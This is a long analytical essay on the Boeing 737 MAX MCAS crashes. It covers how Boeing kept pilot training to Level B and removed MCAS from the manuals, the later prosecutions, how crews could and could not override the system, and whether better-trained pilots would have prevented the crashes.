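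Validation of this kind would be a real improvement, but it would not reach the precision that the hazard classes imply. The danger lies with the slowest crews, so an average response time is of little use. To show with the usual 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 10,000 would take longer than ten seconds, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a single slow response. The experiments above used 16 to 56 pilots. Manufacturers collect some response times and error rates, but according to Cardosi and colleagues they treat them as proprietary and rarely publish them.

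Small experiments can show which faults people handle badly and whether a design change helps. In a French simulator study by Dehais and colleagues (2015), the autopilot unexpectedly levelled the aircraft during a descent to stop it from going too fast. Only 7 of the 16 pilots, most of them fairly inexperienced, worked out what was happening and slowed down, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue that pointed out the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, all the pilots responded appropriately, and faster. Response time therefore depends partly on the aircraft's design. The MAX had no alert for an MCAS activation, so its crews had to rely on what they already knew about the system.

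## Why were pilots told and trained so little about MCAS?

Most 737 MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG), to need only a short computer course to move to the MAX. A new function that could push the nose down threatened that plan, so Boeing's staff described MCAS as a small addition to an older function and later had it removed from the manuals.

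### Type ratings and differences training

A pilot needs a type rating to command a large airliner. This qualification covers one type of aircraft and takes weeks of classroom and simulator work. Closely related variants, such as the NG and the MAX, can share a rating, so a pilot who already flies one needs only differences training on what is new in the other.

The FAA has five levels of differences training. Level A is for differences that pilots should know about but that hardly affect how they operate the aircraft. Pilots can read a bulletin or some highlighted pages, and nobody has to check that they remember it. Level B is for differences that change procedures only slightly. Pilots attend a lecture or take a computer course, then pass a test, which can be a self-test on the computer. Levels C and D use increasingly realistic training devices, and Level E requires a full flight simulator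 or the aircraft itself. The level therefore affects what pilots can learn. A computer course can teach them that a system exists and which switches stop it, but not how the column feels as it gets heavier.

Boeing aimed for the MAX to require at most 16 hours of Level B training. The FAA eventually approved a course that it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

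Airlines save money this way because pilots in training are not flying passengers, and because simulators are scarce. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If each pair of pilots trained for three hours and the simulator ran 16 hours a day for nothing else, training them all would take about 13 months. Until then, the airline could not freely assign its 737 pilots to either model, and that flexibility is much of the appeal of having two models under one rating.

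### What a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing

Boeing had promised its customers that they would avoid this expense. Its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, required Boeing to pay $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training, or more than 10 hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also have to reimburse Southwest for training expenses beyond 10 hours.

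The House committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. The estimate appears to count the 34 aircraft Southwest already had, 246 on firm order and 115 on option. It is probably an upper limit, because Southwest might not have taken up every option. Boeing might also have owed only the training expenses if pilots could fly both models interchangeably after a simulator session. But Boeing had made similar promises to other customers.

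In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. The FAA did not decide this until two years later. Slides that Boeing prepared for Ethiopian Airlines that March also promised Level B training only, with a small note that this was "pending 737 MAX certification".

By then the training target was also affecting the design. The committee found that it discouraged Boeing from adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which gives pilots a calculated speed to check against the usual sensors, because the FAA might then have required simulator time.

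### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In November 2012, Boeing planned a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to operate. Boeing dropped it and instead used the existing failure light for the Speed Trim System, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer without a command from the pilot. The MCAS light would not have warned the accident crews, because on those flights MCAS was operating when it should not have been. But pilots would have learned that MCAS existed when they learned what the light meant.

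In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. An entry in the company's tracking database described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since manuals and training would have to change. It suggested calling the function "revised speed trim" instead. The group decided to keep the name inside Boeing and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. One employee wrote in a summary of the meeting that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

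The description was technically accurate, because MCAS is part of the Speed Trim System. Boeing also says it identified MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so. Two slides in a July 2014 presentation to Southwest explained what MCAS was for and when it operated, but Southwest did not pass this on to its pilots.

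One of the two presenters was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who dealt with the FAA on training. The leaders of the MAX programme met at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016 and approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. At 11:16 that morning, Forkner emailed an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

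In January 2017, two months before the FAA certified the MAX, Forkner asked the agency to also remove MCAS from the differences tables, which list the changes between two variants and the training each change needs. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots about nose-down trim without naming MCAS. Boeing first explained the system to all 737 operators on 10 November 2018.

### What the FAA's training group knew

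The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle decided how much training the MAX needed, through a panel called the Flight Standardization Board. In May 2015 one of the group's officials wrote that Boeing's case for Level B training was probably insufficient, and listed six new systems that might require more, but MCAS was not among them. The official thought pilots would need a full flight simulator for at least one of the six, and observed that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers.

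Boeing eventually satisfied the group about the six systems. The board flew the aircraft in 2016, and on 17 August the FAA provisionally approved Level B training. The group knew only about the earlier, weaker version of MCAS and did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing replies that it told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff saw it operate during certification flights. This is consistent with the training group not knowing about the expansion, because the FAA's certification staff and training group worked largely apart. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected parts of the FAA in fragments. The FAA therefore shares the blame for not passing on what some of its staff knew. But it was Boeing that asked the training group to delete references to MCAS, and Boeing had all the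 information the group needed to judge the request.

Forkner was under pressure to get Level B. He told a colleague in 2014 that if Boeing lost it, the blame would fall on him, and the next year he called losing it a "planet-killer for the MAX". A month after the FAA's decision, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the training.

The FAA's decision left airlines free to train their pilots more. In June 2017 Boeing's Forkner complained in a message that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, perhaps because of "their own stupidity". Over the next two days he told a customer by email, whose name is blacked out, that its pilots had "absolutely no reason" to use one. He wrote that once the engines were running, the only procedural difference from the NG was the position of the landing gear handle. According to the committee, he talked that airline out of the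 extra training, though a simulator session might not have included an MCAS fault, since the training material no longer covered MCAS.

### The prosecutions

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and at once agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance with fraud laws. Prosecutors also charged Forkner, but a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022.

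The case against the company lasted much longer. In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), an article by the crash families' lawyer. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and proposed to withdraw the charge. In return, Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine and another $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

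O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He thought the deal did not secure the accountability that public safety required, but held that he could not block it on that ground. Prosecutors defended the deal partly by pointing to the risk that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Dozens of families appealed, arguing that the Justice Department had not properly consulted them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on 31 March 2026 and had refused to rehear the case by 26 May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

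No trial therefore decided whether Boeing had defrauded the FAA. O'Connor had earlier found that the people who died were victims of the alleged crime, reasoning that an honest account of MCAS would have led to training that prevented the crashes. But he made that finding in a dispute over the families' rights, and no jury considered it. Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove their case against one employee, and it leaves open whether the company behaved reasonably.

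### Boeing's reasons

In his March 2016 email, Forkner justified the deletion by writing that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This fairly described its intended use, since airline pilots rarely come close to a stall. But a faulty vane could activate it during an ordinary climb, a possibility that Boeing's own hazard assessment covered. Pilots might therefore have to deal with a failure of MCAS even though they would almost never need it.

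Boeing also argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Three months after the Lion Air crash, it was still telling the FAA that MCAS made no difference to the knowledge or skills that pilots needed. The crew that landed safely in Jakarta is the best evidence for this view, because they stopped the stabilizer without having heard of MCAS. However, according to a press report that the House committee cites, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told them to cut power to the stabilizer motor.

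KNKT identified a more basic problem with this argument. A crew that doesn't know about MCAS may mistake its movements for normal operation of the Speed Trim System, which also turns the trim wheel without a command from the pilots. MCAS moves the stabilizer faster, but pilots are unlikely to look for a difference in speed if they don't know there are two systems.

In October 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company did not want to add more to the training manual than pilots would find useful. That principle is sensible, as the Lion Air first officer's struggle to find the right checklist shows, but explaining what MCAS did, what could set it off wrongly and how to stop it would take only a few sentences. The notes from 2013 are about cost and certification and do not mention overloading pilots. However, no senior managers were at that meeting, and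 even the committee's majority staff, severe critics of Boeing, wrote that it was difficult to know whether the company had been deliberately deceptive or had shown poor judgement. At the same hearing as Muilenburg, John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, accepted that pilots wanted more information and said the manuals would include it.

The two most senior managers of the MAX programme made the better argument that similarity is a safety feature. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager, described a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and a MAX from there to Detroit. If the two aircraft handle alike, the pilot doesn't have to keep remembering which one they are flying. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said that a requirement for more training would have meant Boeing had failed to make a safe aircraft.

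Similarity reduces errors in normal flying, which is nearly all flying. But the accident crews faced a difference that appeared only when something failed, and their experience of the NG gave them no reason to expect it. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots need training with new automation to learn how it works, where its limits are and how to recover when it fails. For this reason, she thought pilots should have had simulator training on MCAS.

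### What the hazard rating assumed about training

A Boeing engineer had raised a similar point in 2012, after the simulator run with the ten-second response, in an email to colleagues about how to rate an unwanted activation during a steep, tightening turn. The engineer asked whether pilots with "training/knowledge" of MCAS would respond quickly enough for a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should rate the fault catastrophic because some pilots would not recognise it in time. Boeing chose hazardous, and its internal design documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated that this rating depended on "pilot training to recognize the runaway" and teamwork between the pilots.

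Boeing issued one version of that document on 30 March 2016, the day Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the manuals. Pilots still trained for an ordinary runaway, so Boeing could say it had met the condition as written. But it had removed the knowledge of MCAS that the engineer had asked about, and pilots with that knowledge are more likely to recognise an unusual runaway.

Boeing's safety case thus relied on pilots' knowledge to allow simpler hardware, even though Boeing was reducing that knowledge to save airlines money on training. It is as if the car maker left out a second speed sensor because drivers would recognise a cruise control fault, then didn't mention cruise control in the owner's handbook to keep it short.

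Some people at Boeing noticed the tension elsewhere in the programme. In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague were writing checklists for a different system, and Forkner suggested they "sell" one trimming technique as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill". His colleague doubted that younger pilots and those who relied heavily on automation would still find it intuitive. "Probably true," Forkner replied, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements."

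The relevant facts about MCAS were scattered among different people. Teal told the committee that when he approved the system, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Forkner may not have known that MCAS had become more powerful when he asked to delete references to it. Nobody seems to have compared what the engineers assumed about pilots with what the two-hour course would teach them.

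## Could the pilots override MCAS?

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots recognising an unwanted MCAS movement and being able to stop it. They could try the control column, the electric trim switches on the control wheel, the cutout switches and the hand-turned trim wheel, each of which helped up to a point.

### Pulling the column

Pulling the column back raises the elevators, which push the tail down. On earlier versions of the 737, pulling back also stopped nose-down trim, but Boeing removed that protection for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling.

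Satcom Guru (2018) explained the difference within three weeks of the Lion Air crash, in a post based on unofficial information. When a pilot trims with the switches on the control wheel, the command passes through another switch that opens if the column moves far enough the other way, cutting off the command. Automatic trim commands come from a flight control computer, which receives a signal when the pilot pulls against the trim. The computer's software stopped the trim during Speed Trim, the older automatic function, but not during MCAS.

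Pilots who had learned that pulling back on the column stops the trim would find out in the middle of an emergency that it no longer did. The post's author was surprised that the FAA's emergency directive did not mention this, and thought one phrase in it implied that pulling back would still stop the trim.

The pilots could still hold the nose up by pulling on the column, at least for a while. EAIB found that after the Ethiopian crew cut out the trim motor, the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The aircraft swung between climbing at 4,400 feet per minute and descending at 2,500, but it gained height overall, from about 1,500 feet above the airfield to about 6,200. The stabilizer was at 2.3 units during this time. After the last MCAS activation moved it to 1 unit, the nose kept dropping even though the crew pulled with a force that EAIB calculated as up to 110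 pounds in one part of its report and up to 180 in another.

### The trim switches and the five-second restart

The trim switches were the best defence while they had power. Pressing them nose up stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer back, and MCAS could not move it again while the pilot kept pressing. But MCAS could restart five seconds after the pilot let go.

The FAA found that releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, however briefly the pilot had pressed it. The Ethiopian recordings fit this finding. Each repeat command came about five seconds after a pilot had trimmed. During the roughly two and a half minutes that the cutout switches were off, the recorder logged only one MCAS command, five seconds after the captain's last trim input. A pilot who tapped the trim switch for a second therefore recovered a fraction of a degree and allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees.

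Fully reversing an MCAS command also took longer than the command itself, because the pilot's switches moved the stabilizer at about 0.2 degrees per second and MCAS moved it at 0.27. If MCAS runs for *r* seconds and the pilot trims back for *p* seconds, the stabilizer ends up 0.27*r* − 0.2*p* degrees further nose down than before. To return it to its starting position, the pilot has to trim for 1.35 times as long as MCAS ran, which is about 12.5 seconds for a full command.

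The recordings show what happened when pilots trimmed for longer or shorter than this. One unit on the trim scale is about one degree.

| Flight | MCAS command | Pilot's nose-up trim | Stabilizer position (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, captain, last six minutes | More than 20 commands | Mostly 3 to 9 seconds each | Held between about 4.5 and 6.3 |
| Lion Air 610, first officer, last minute | Up to 8 seconds each | 1 to 4 seconds each | 5.4 to 0.3 |
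| Ethiopian 302, first command | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1, then back to 2.3 |
| Ethiopian 302, second command | About 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 2.3 to about 0.5 (calculated), then back to 2.3 |
| Ethiopian 302, last command | 5 seconds | None | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The Lion Air captain faced a new MCAS command every 14 to 18 seconds and kept up with them. If he let MCAS run for four seconds each time, it moved the stabilizer by 1.1 degrees. Undoing that took about 5.4 seconds, and MCAS started again five seconds later. He could continue as long as his attention and patience lasted, but he had little time to work out what was wrong.

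The first officer's corrections were only a few seconds shorter than the captain's. If MCAS ran for eight seconds and he trimmed back for two and a half, he lost about 1.7 units of trim each time. Three such cycles would take about 47 seconds and lose five units, which is close to what the recorder shows for his last minute. The aircraft could become uncontrollable even while the pilots were still making some trim corrections.

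The NTSB noted that the Ethiopian aircraft was still out of trim after the captain cancelled the second MCAS command. Had he held the trim switch for another 11 or 12 seconds, he would have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units, its position before MCAS first activated. Instead, the crew used the cutout switches.

### The cutout switches

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was the fastest way to move the stabilizer back.

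The earlier 737 also had two cutout switches. According to Satcom Guru, one blocked the automatic trim commands and the other cut power to the trim motor, so a pilot could use the first to stop a faulty automatic function and keep the electric trim. The post assumed that this was still true of the MAX, but on the MAX either switch disabled both kinds of trim. This is consistent with EAIB's statement that the flight recorder logs a pilot's electric trim command only when both switches are in the normal position.

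The change would have mattered only to a crew who understood that the fault was in the automatic trim and deliberately used one of the two switches. The runaway stabilizer procedure tells pilots to move both, and a crew that did so would have lost electric trim on either aircraft. On the MAX, even a crew who understood the fault could not cut off MCAS without also losing electric trim.

This made the order of the steps important. A crew that trimmed the aircraft properly before cutting out the motor had a manageable aircraft. The crew who landed in Jakarta used the switches in that order. A crew that cut out the motor too early was left with whatever trim error MCAS had caused. A note in the FAA's emergency directive said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting out the motor, but it presented this as optional and did not explain that electric trim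 would be unavailable afterwards.

### The trim wheel

With the motor disconnected, pilots can move the stabilizer only with the trim wheel, which turns a screw that tilts it. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) uses a figure of 18 turns of the wheel per degree. To get back from 2.3 units to 4.6, the Ethiopian first officer would have needed about 41 turns, or 41 seconds at one turn per second, even if the wheel had moved freely.

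The manual trim wheel was hard to turn because of the air load on the stabilizer. MCAS trims the nose down by raising the stabilizer's front edge. When the pilots pull back to keep the nose up, the elevators at the rear edge rise and the air pushes down on them. This tends to tilt the front edge further up, so a pilot turning the wheel to lower it has to work against a force that grows as the crew pulls harder.

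The load also grows with the square of the airspeed. The Ethiopian aircraft was flying at about 267 knots when MCAS first activated and at 360 to 375 knots when the first officer tried to turn the wheel, which nearly doubles the load for the same stabilizer and elevator positions. Easing the pull on the column reduces the load on the wheel but lets the nose drop, which few pilots would willingly do close to the ground with a "pull up" warning sounding.

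The FAA looked into trim wheel forces before it let the MAX fly again. Boeing calculated them with a simulator model that it had checked in flight tests, and measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the wheels. It concluded that the aircraft met the requirements up to its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The Ethiopian flight was going faster than that when its first officer tried to turn the wheel, so the finding does not apply to it. The aircraft should not have been flying that fast, but a crew fighting an out-of-trim aircraft is quite likely to lose track of its speed.

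A pilot could also grab the trim wheel to stop the motor from turning it. Satcom Guru lists this as a last resort that a safety analysis probably could not depend on. Grabbing the wheel would stop the stabilizer from moving further but would not return it to its earlier position.

### How flight 302 became trapped

By the time the Ethiopian crew cut out the trim motor, the aircraft needed both pilots pulling on their columns, but the first officer had to let go of his to turn the manual trim wheel. The captain had repeatedly asked him to pull, and after a few seconds at the wheel the first officer went back to helping him.

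Meanwhile the aircraft kept accelerating, which made the wheel harder to turn. EAIB found that the bad vane made the left and right airspeeds disagree, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The crew got no explicit alert about this, and the engines stayed near take-off power. The pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back by hand, and both had called out the speed, so this is probably the strongest criticism of how they flew. Reducing thrust would have tended to lower the nose at first, because the engines hang below the wings, but it would have stopped the load on the tail from growing.

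Restoring power to the motor was reasonable, even though the FAA's directive said not to, because it was the only quick way left to move the stabilizer. According to the NTSB, the stabilizer did respond to the two brief trim inputs that followed. The same 11 or 12 seconds of continuous trimming would still have brought it back to 4.6 units. MCAS could not have moved it during that time, and the crew would then have had five seconds to cut out the motor again. Instead, the crew made two short inputs that recovered very little, and releasing the switch reset MCAS.

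In principle, the crew could have recovered by holding the trim switch down until the force on the column was gone. But they would have had to know to keep holding it, because MCAS would return five seconds after they released it. The FAA had told them in its directive that the trim could restart, but a crew pulling with nearly 100 pounds of force would have struggled to work out from that what to do.

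### Should the pilot or the automation have the last word?

The crashes also raise the design question of whether the pilot or the automation should prevail when they disagree. The original MCAS could keep pushing against the pilot, whereas the redesigned version activates once for each high reading and leaves the pilot enough elevator to overcome it. Curran and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, tried to answer the question by simulation, and they think it is a mistake to always give either side priority.

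The researchers rebuilt both versions of MCAS from public information in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, and wrote scripts to act as the pilot. To check the model, they ran 225 take-offs and 100 landings and compared a simulated Lion Air 610 with the real flight path. They then simulated a wrong reading from one angle-of-attack vane, varied the size and duration of the error and the pilot's delay, and searched for the point at which the aircraft could not recover.

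With the original MCAS and an 18-degree error lasting 50 seconds, the scripted pilot saved the aircraft only by responding within 2.8 seconds. When the pilot took five seconds to respond, the aircraft was lost if the error lasted more than about 40 seconds, by which time MCAS had activated three times. With the redesigned MCAS, the aircraft survived every fault in a single vane, because the new version compares the two vanes. The redesigned version did worse when the scripted pilot caused a stall by raising the nose to 50 degrees. The pilot then had 3.9 seconds to begin recovering, compared with 5.6 seconds under the original version, which could push the nose down repeatedly.

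The researchers' own design, SA-MCAS, estimates the angle of attack from other measurements in two ways and discards any vane reading that does not match. It can activate repeatedly if it still detects a stall. In the simulations, it withstood all the vane faults and gave the pilot 5.6 seconds to recover from the stall.

Checking the vanes against an independent estimate is a good idea, because two vanes can be wrong in the same way. The researchers say their design would handle that case, but their stress tests put an error in only one vane at a time. The time limits are much less convincing. The scripted pilot corrects the stabilizer by turning the trim wheel 3.5 times a second and never uses the electric trim switches, yet the researchers calculate that keeping up with repeated MCAS commands would take more than four turns a second. They also write that the original MCAS had no cutoff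 switch, which contradicts the NTSB's account and the recordings.

As a result, the simulation is too pessimistic about real crews. It predicts that no pilot can save the aircraft if the vane error lasts long enough, yet the night before the Lion Air crash, a crew flew the whole way to Jakarta with a bad vane and landed. The stall test is also extreme, since the Ethiopian aircraft's nose was only about 15 degrees up just after take-off. No human pilots took part in the study, so it does not show how quickly people would recognise either problem.

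The study shows that giving pilots final authority has a drawback when the pilot is the one making the mistake. The researchers still think pilots should be able to switch SA-MCAS off if its algorithm goes wrong, though they acknowledge that this may seem to contradict their argument. Software that decides whom to trust can also be wrong, so someone still needs a working override.

### What an effective override needs

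Pressing the brake in the cruise control example turns the system off until the driver sets it again. It also slows the car, which corrects the extra speed the fault caused. Drivers don't need to know why the car surged, and they would have pressed the brake anyway.

No single control on the MAX could both undo MCAS's movement of the stabilizer and stop MCAS from moving it again. Pilots had to reverse the movement with the trim switches, holding them for much longer than a quick correction, and then turn off MCAS with the cutout switches. If they got this wrong, they were meant to correct the trim with the trim wheel, but that depended on the aircraft's speed and on having a free hand.

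A person who overrides automation should be able to return the system to a safe state with the strength and attention they will have at that moment. One way to ensure this is to limit how far the automation can move the system before anyone intervenes. The FAA took this approach when it required that pilots be able to control the MAX with basic flying techniques after a false MCAS activation.

It also affects how manufacturers should test an override. The MAX passes a test that starts with the aircraft in trim and checks whether the cutout switches stop the motor. A more useful test would start with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, the aircraft accelerating and both pilots pulling on their columns, and check whether they can return to level flight without having to hold heavy force on the column.

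## Would better-informed or better-trained crews have made the design safe?

From November 2018 to March 2019, while Boeing worked on new software, airlines flew the MAX with the original MCAS and relied on written warnings to protect against another false activation. If the Lion Air crew had lacked only knowledge, those warnings should have made the aircraft safe.

### What pilots learned after the Lion Air crash

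Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, eight days after the crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft repeatedly trim itself nose down until pilots used both cutout switches. It also listed nine possible signs of the fault, including a stick shaker active on only one side, disagreeing airspeeds and an autopilot that would not engage.

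The next day, the FAA issued its emergency directive with an almost identical list. A crew that noticed uncommanded trim together with any sign on the list now had to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA mentioned MCAS by name, though the FAA had included the name in a draft before removing it. Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's administrator the following year, explained that the name might confuse pilots in an emergency because it was not in their manuals. He thought it more important for a crew to recognise a runaway stabilizer than to troubleshoot MCAS. He had a point, since a memorised procedure is useful because pilots can carry it out without knowing the cause. But a crew that understood MCAS would have been more likely to realise that they should trim fully before using the cutout switches.

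Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, called the directive "clearly insufficient". She objected that the FAA had not explained how MCAS used the angle-of-attack sensor or required any training on it. She also thought the long list of signs did not point clearly enough to this fault. One of the nine signs, an alert that the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because a software error had tied it to an optional display. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017, but in its bulletin it noted only that the alert would appear if the airline had bought the option.

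On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a message that named MCAS and explained when it activated, how fast and how far it moved the stabilizer, and that it could activate repeatedly. A pilot who read the message knew most of the relevant facts, but nobody had required pilots to practise using them. In January 2019, Boeing proposed that pilots moving to the MAX receive only Level A training on MCAS, which means reading about it. On 1 March, the FAA's training board agreed to evaluate this but warned Boeing that the proposal might fail, because Level A is meant for changes that pilots can forget without endangering the flight. The evaluation was scheduled for 13 March in simulators, but the FAA grounded the aircraft that day.

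The four months between the FAA's directive and the Ethiopian crash were therefore a test of written information, not of simulator training.

### One pilot in 100

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. Even with the directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one crash every two years.

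The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The estimate of 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) works out to one every 9,600 aircraft-years. If it was right, 400 aircraft flying for seven months would have had a 2% to 3% chance of a crash among them, which makes the decision less reckless than it sounds. That was still a high risk to accept for a known fault, and airlines increased it by taking delivery of nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

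The estimate depended heavily on the share of pilots who would fail. The House committee thought the FAA's figure of one in 100 was far too optimistic, since one of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly in a simulator. One slow run can't establish a percentage, but even the FAA's figure undermined Boeing's safety case. If a vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours and a mishandled failure destroys the aircraft, the major rating is justified only if no more than one crew in 10,000 mishandles the failure. The FAA was now assuming a rate a hundred times higher.

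Officials still described pilots as the protection against the fault. On 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because the function and a trained pilot worked together as a system. A union representative replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known MCAS was on the aircraft. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by saying that "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

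### What the Ethiopian crew did with the warnings

The only crew known to have faced the fault after the warnings lost the aircraft. If the FAA's estimate was right, the chance of that was one in 100. That is possible, but crews probably failed more often than the FAA assumed.

The warnings probably did some good. The Lion Air 610 crew never used the cutout switches in more than nine minutes of intermittent MCAS activity, whereas the Ethiopian crew used them within 38 seconds. The Ethiopian first officer suggested them twice, perhaps because he knew about the directive, although he may have remembered the older runaway procedure instead.

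After that, the warnings were less useful. The FAA's directive allowed the crew to cut out the motor before re-trimming, but ruled out turning the electric trim back on, as they later did. HeraldNet's *Was pilot error a factor in the Boeing 737 Max crashes* cites a veteran pilot who criticised them for departing from the procedure but completely understood why they did it. The article also cites a trade magazine's report that an American crew found the task nearly impossible when they re-created part of the flight in a simulator.

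Telling pilots which switches to use helped them find the switches but did not give them a reliable way to recover. A simulator session on MCAS might have taught them to keep trimming until the column felt light, but they never had one.

### The case for crew skill

The best evidence that skill could have prevented the crashes is Lion Air flight 043, whose pilots landed in Jakarta even though they knew less about MCAS than the Ethiopian crew did. The recordings also show that both accident crews had chances to recover by trimming for longer, and that the Ethiopian crew could have reduced thrust.

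In AirlineRatings' *Pilot training, skill levels and automation come under intense scrutiny*, Greg Feith, a former NTSB investigator, asked how thorough the MAX training at the two airlines was and how much experience the accident pilots had with that type of aircraft. Three flights are too few to support some commentators' suggestion that American pilots would have coped.

Mechanics and engineers could have prevented the Lion Air crash too. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement vane without noticing. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer in Denpasar tested the vane properly after fitting it, although the FAA reports that a proper test would have revealed the error. The crew of flight 043 then left the stick shaker out of their report. KNKT did not lay all the blame on Boeing and, according to the NTSB, made 25 recommendations to seven organisations, including Lion Air,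 the Indonesian regulator, Boeing and the FAA.

Chandra and colleagues at the Volpe Center found broader support for the value of experience. They studied five accidents that FAA officials had picked as relevant: the two MAX crashes; US Airways 1549, the Airbus that ditched in the Hudson; Qantas 72, an Airbus that pitched down without a command from its pilots; and Qantas 32, an Airbus whose engine broke apart in flight. They treated each crew's response as a series of decisions and actions, and concluded that the judgements of experienced crews were "well reasoned, well timed, and effective". They also noticed that captains sometimes benefited from comparing the displays on the left and right sides of the cockpit, which could have helped on the MAX, where the first officer's instruments were working.

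The finding is plausible, but the study can't show how much experience would have helped against MCAS. The three successful crews all flew Airbuses and faced other faults, so they differed from the MAX crews in more than experience. The researchers also found that time pressure and workload affect how crews respond, and both were severe on the MAX flights. They say experience is hard to measure and call their observations "somewhat speculative".

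### The case against relying on it

Flight 043 is weaker evidence for crew skill than it appears, because it was reportedly the off-duty pilot who advised cutting power to the trim motor. He was free to watch, while the two pilots on duty had to fly the aircraft, talk to controllers and read checklists. A designer cannot assume a spare pilot will be sitting behind the crew. Both crews known to have faced the fault without a spare pilot crashed.

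Probably no one would have discovered what happened on flight 043 if the aircraft had not crashed the next day. Other crews may have recovered from similar faults without investigators hearing about it, so the true recovery rate could be higher than one in three.

Highly skilled pilots also had trouble with MCAS. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked a colleague about a test pilot who had struggled with repeated activations during a flight. The colleague did not think this was a safety problem, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might over time "find themselves in a large mistrim". Two years later, the Lion Air 610 crew ended up in a large mistrim while fighting MCAS.

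In its 2019 report, the NTSB accepted that training, experience and the way an airline operates all affect how people respond to a failure, but cited a view widely held among specialists that engineers should design aircraft so that human errors have limited consequences. Several alarms at once can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right response, and pilots have few opportunities to practise under that kind of stress. This argument does not depend on whether the accident pilots flew well, and the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse their actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

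More training would also not have addressed the Joint Authorities Technical Review's objection that Boeing relied on pilot action before considering how to remove the hazard through design.

Differences between pilots make the problem harder. In September 2019, Koenig and Krisher, in *Safety board*, quoted Clint Balog, who teaches human performance in aviation at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. He said some pilots stay focused through almost any number of warnings, while others "just shut down" after a few lights. Chesley Sullenberger, who ditched an airliner in the Hudson and is probably the best-known example of an expert pilot, told Congress that the startle effect is real and "huge", and interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse a crisis quickly.

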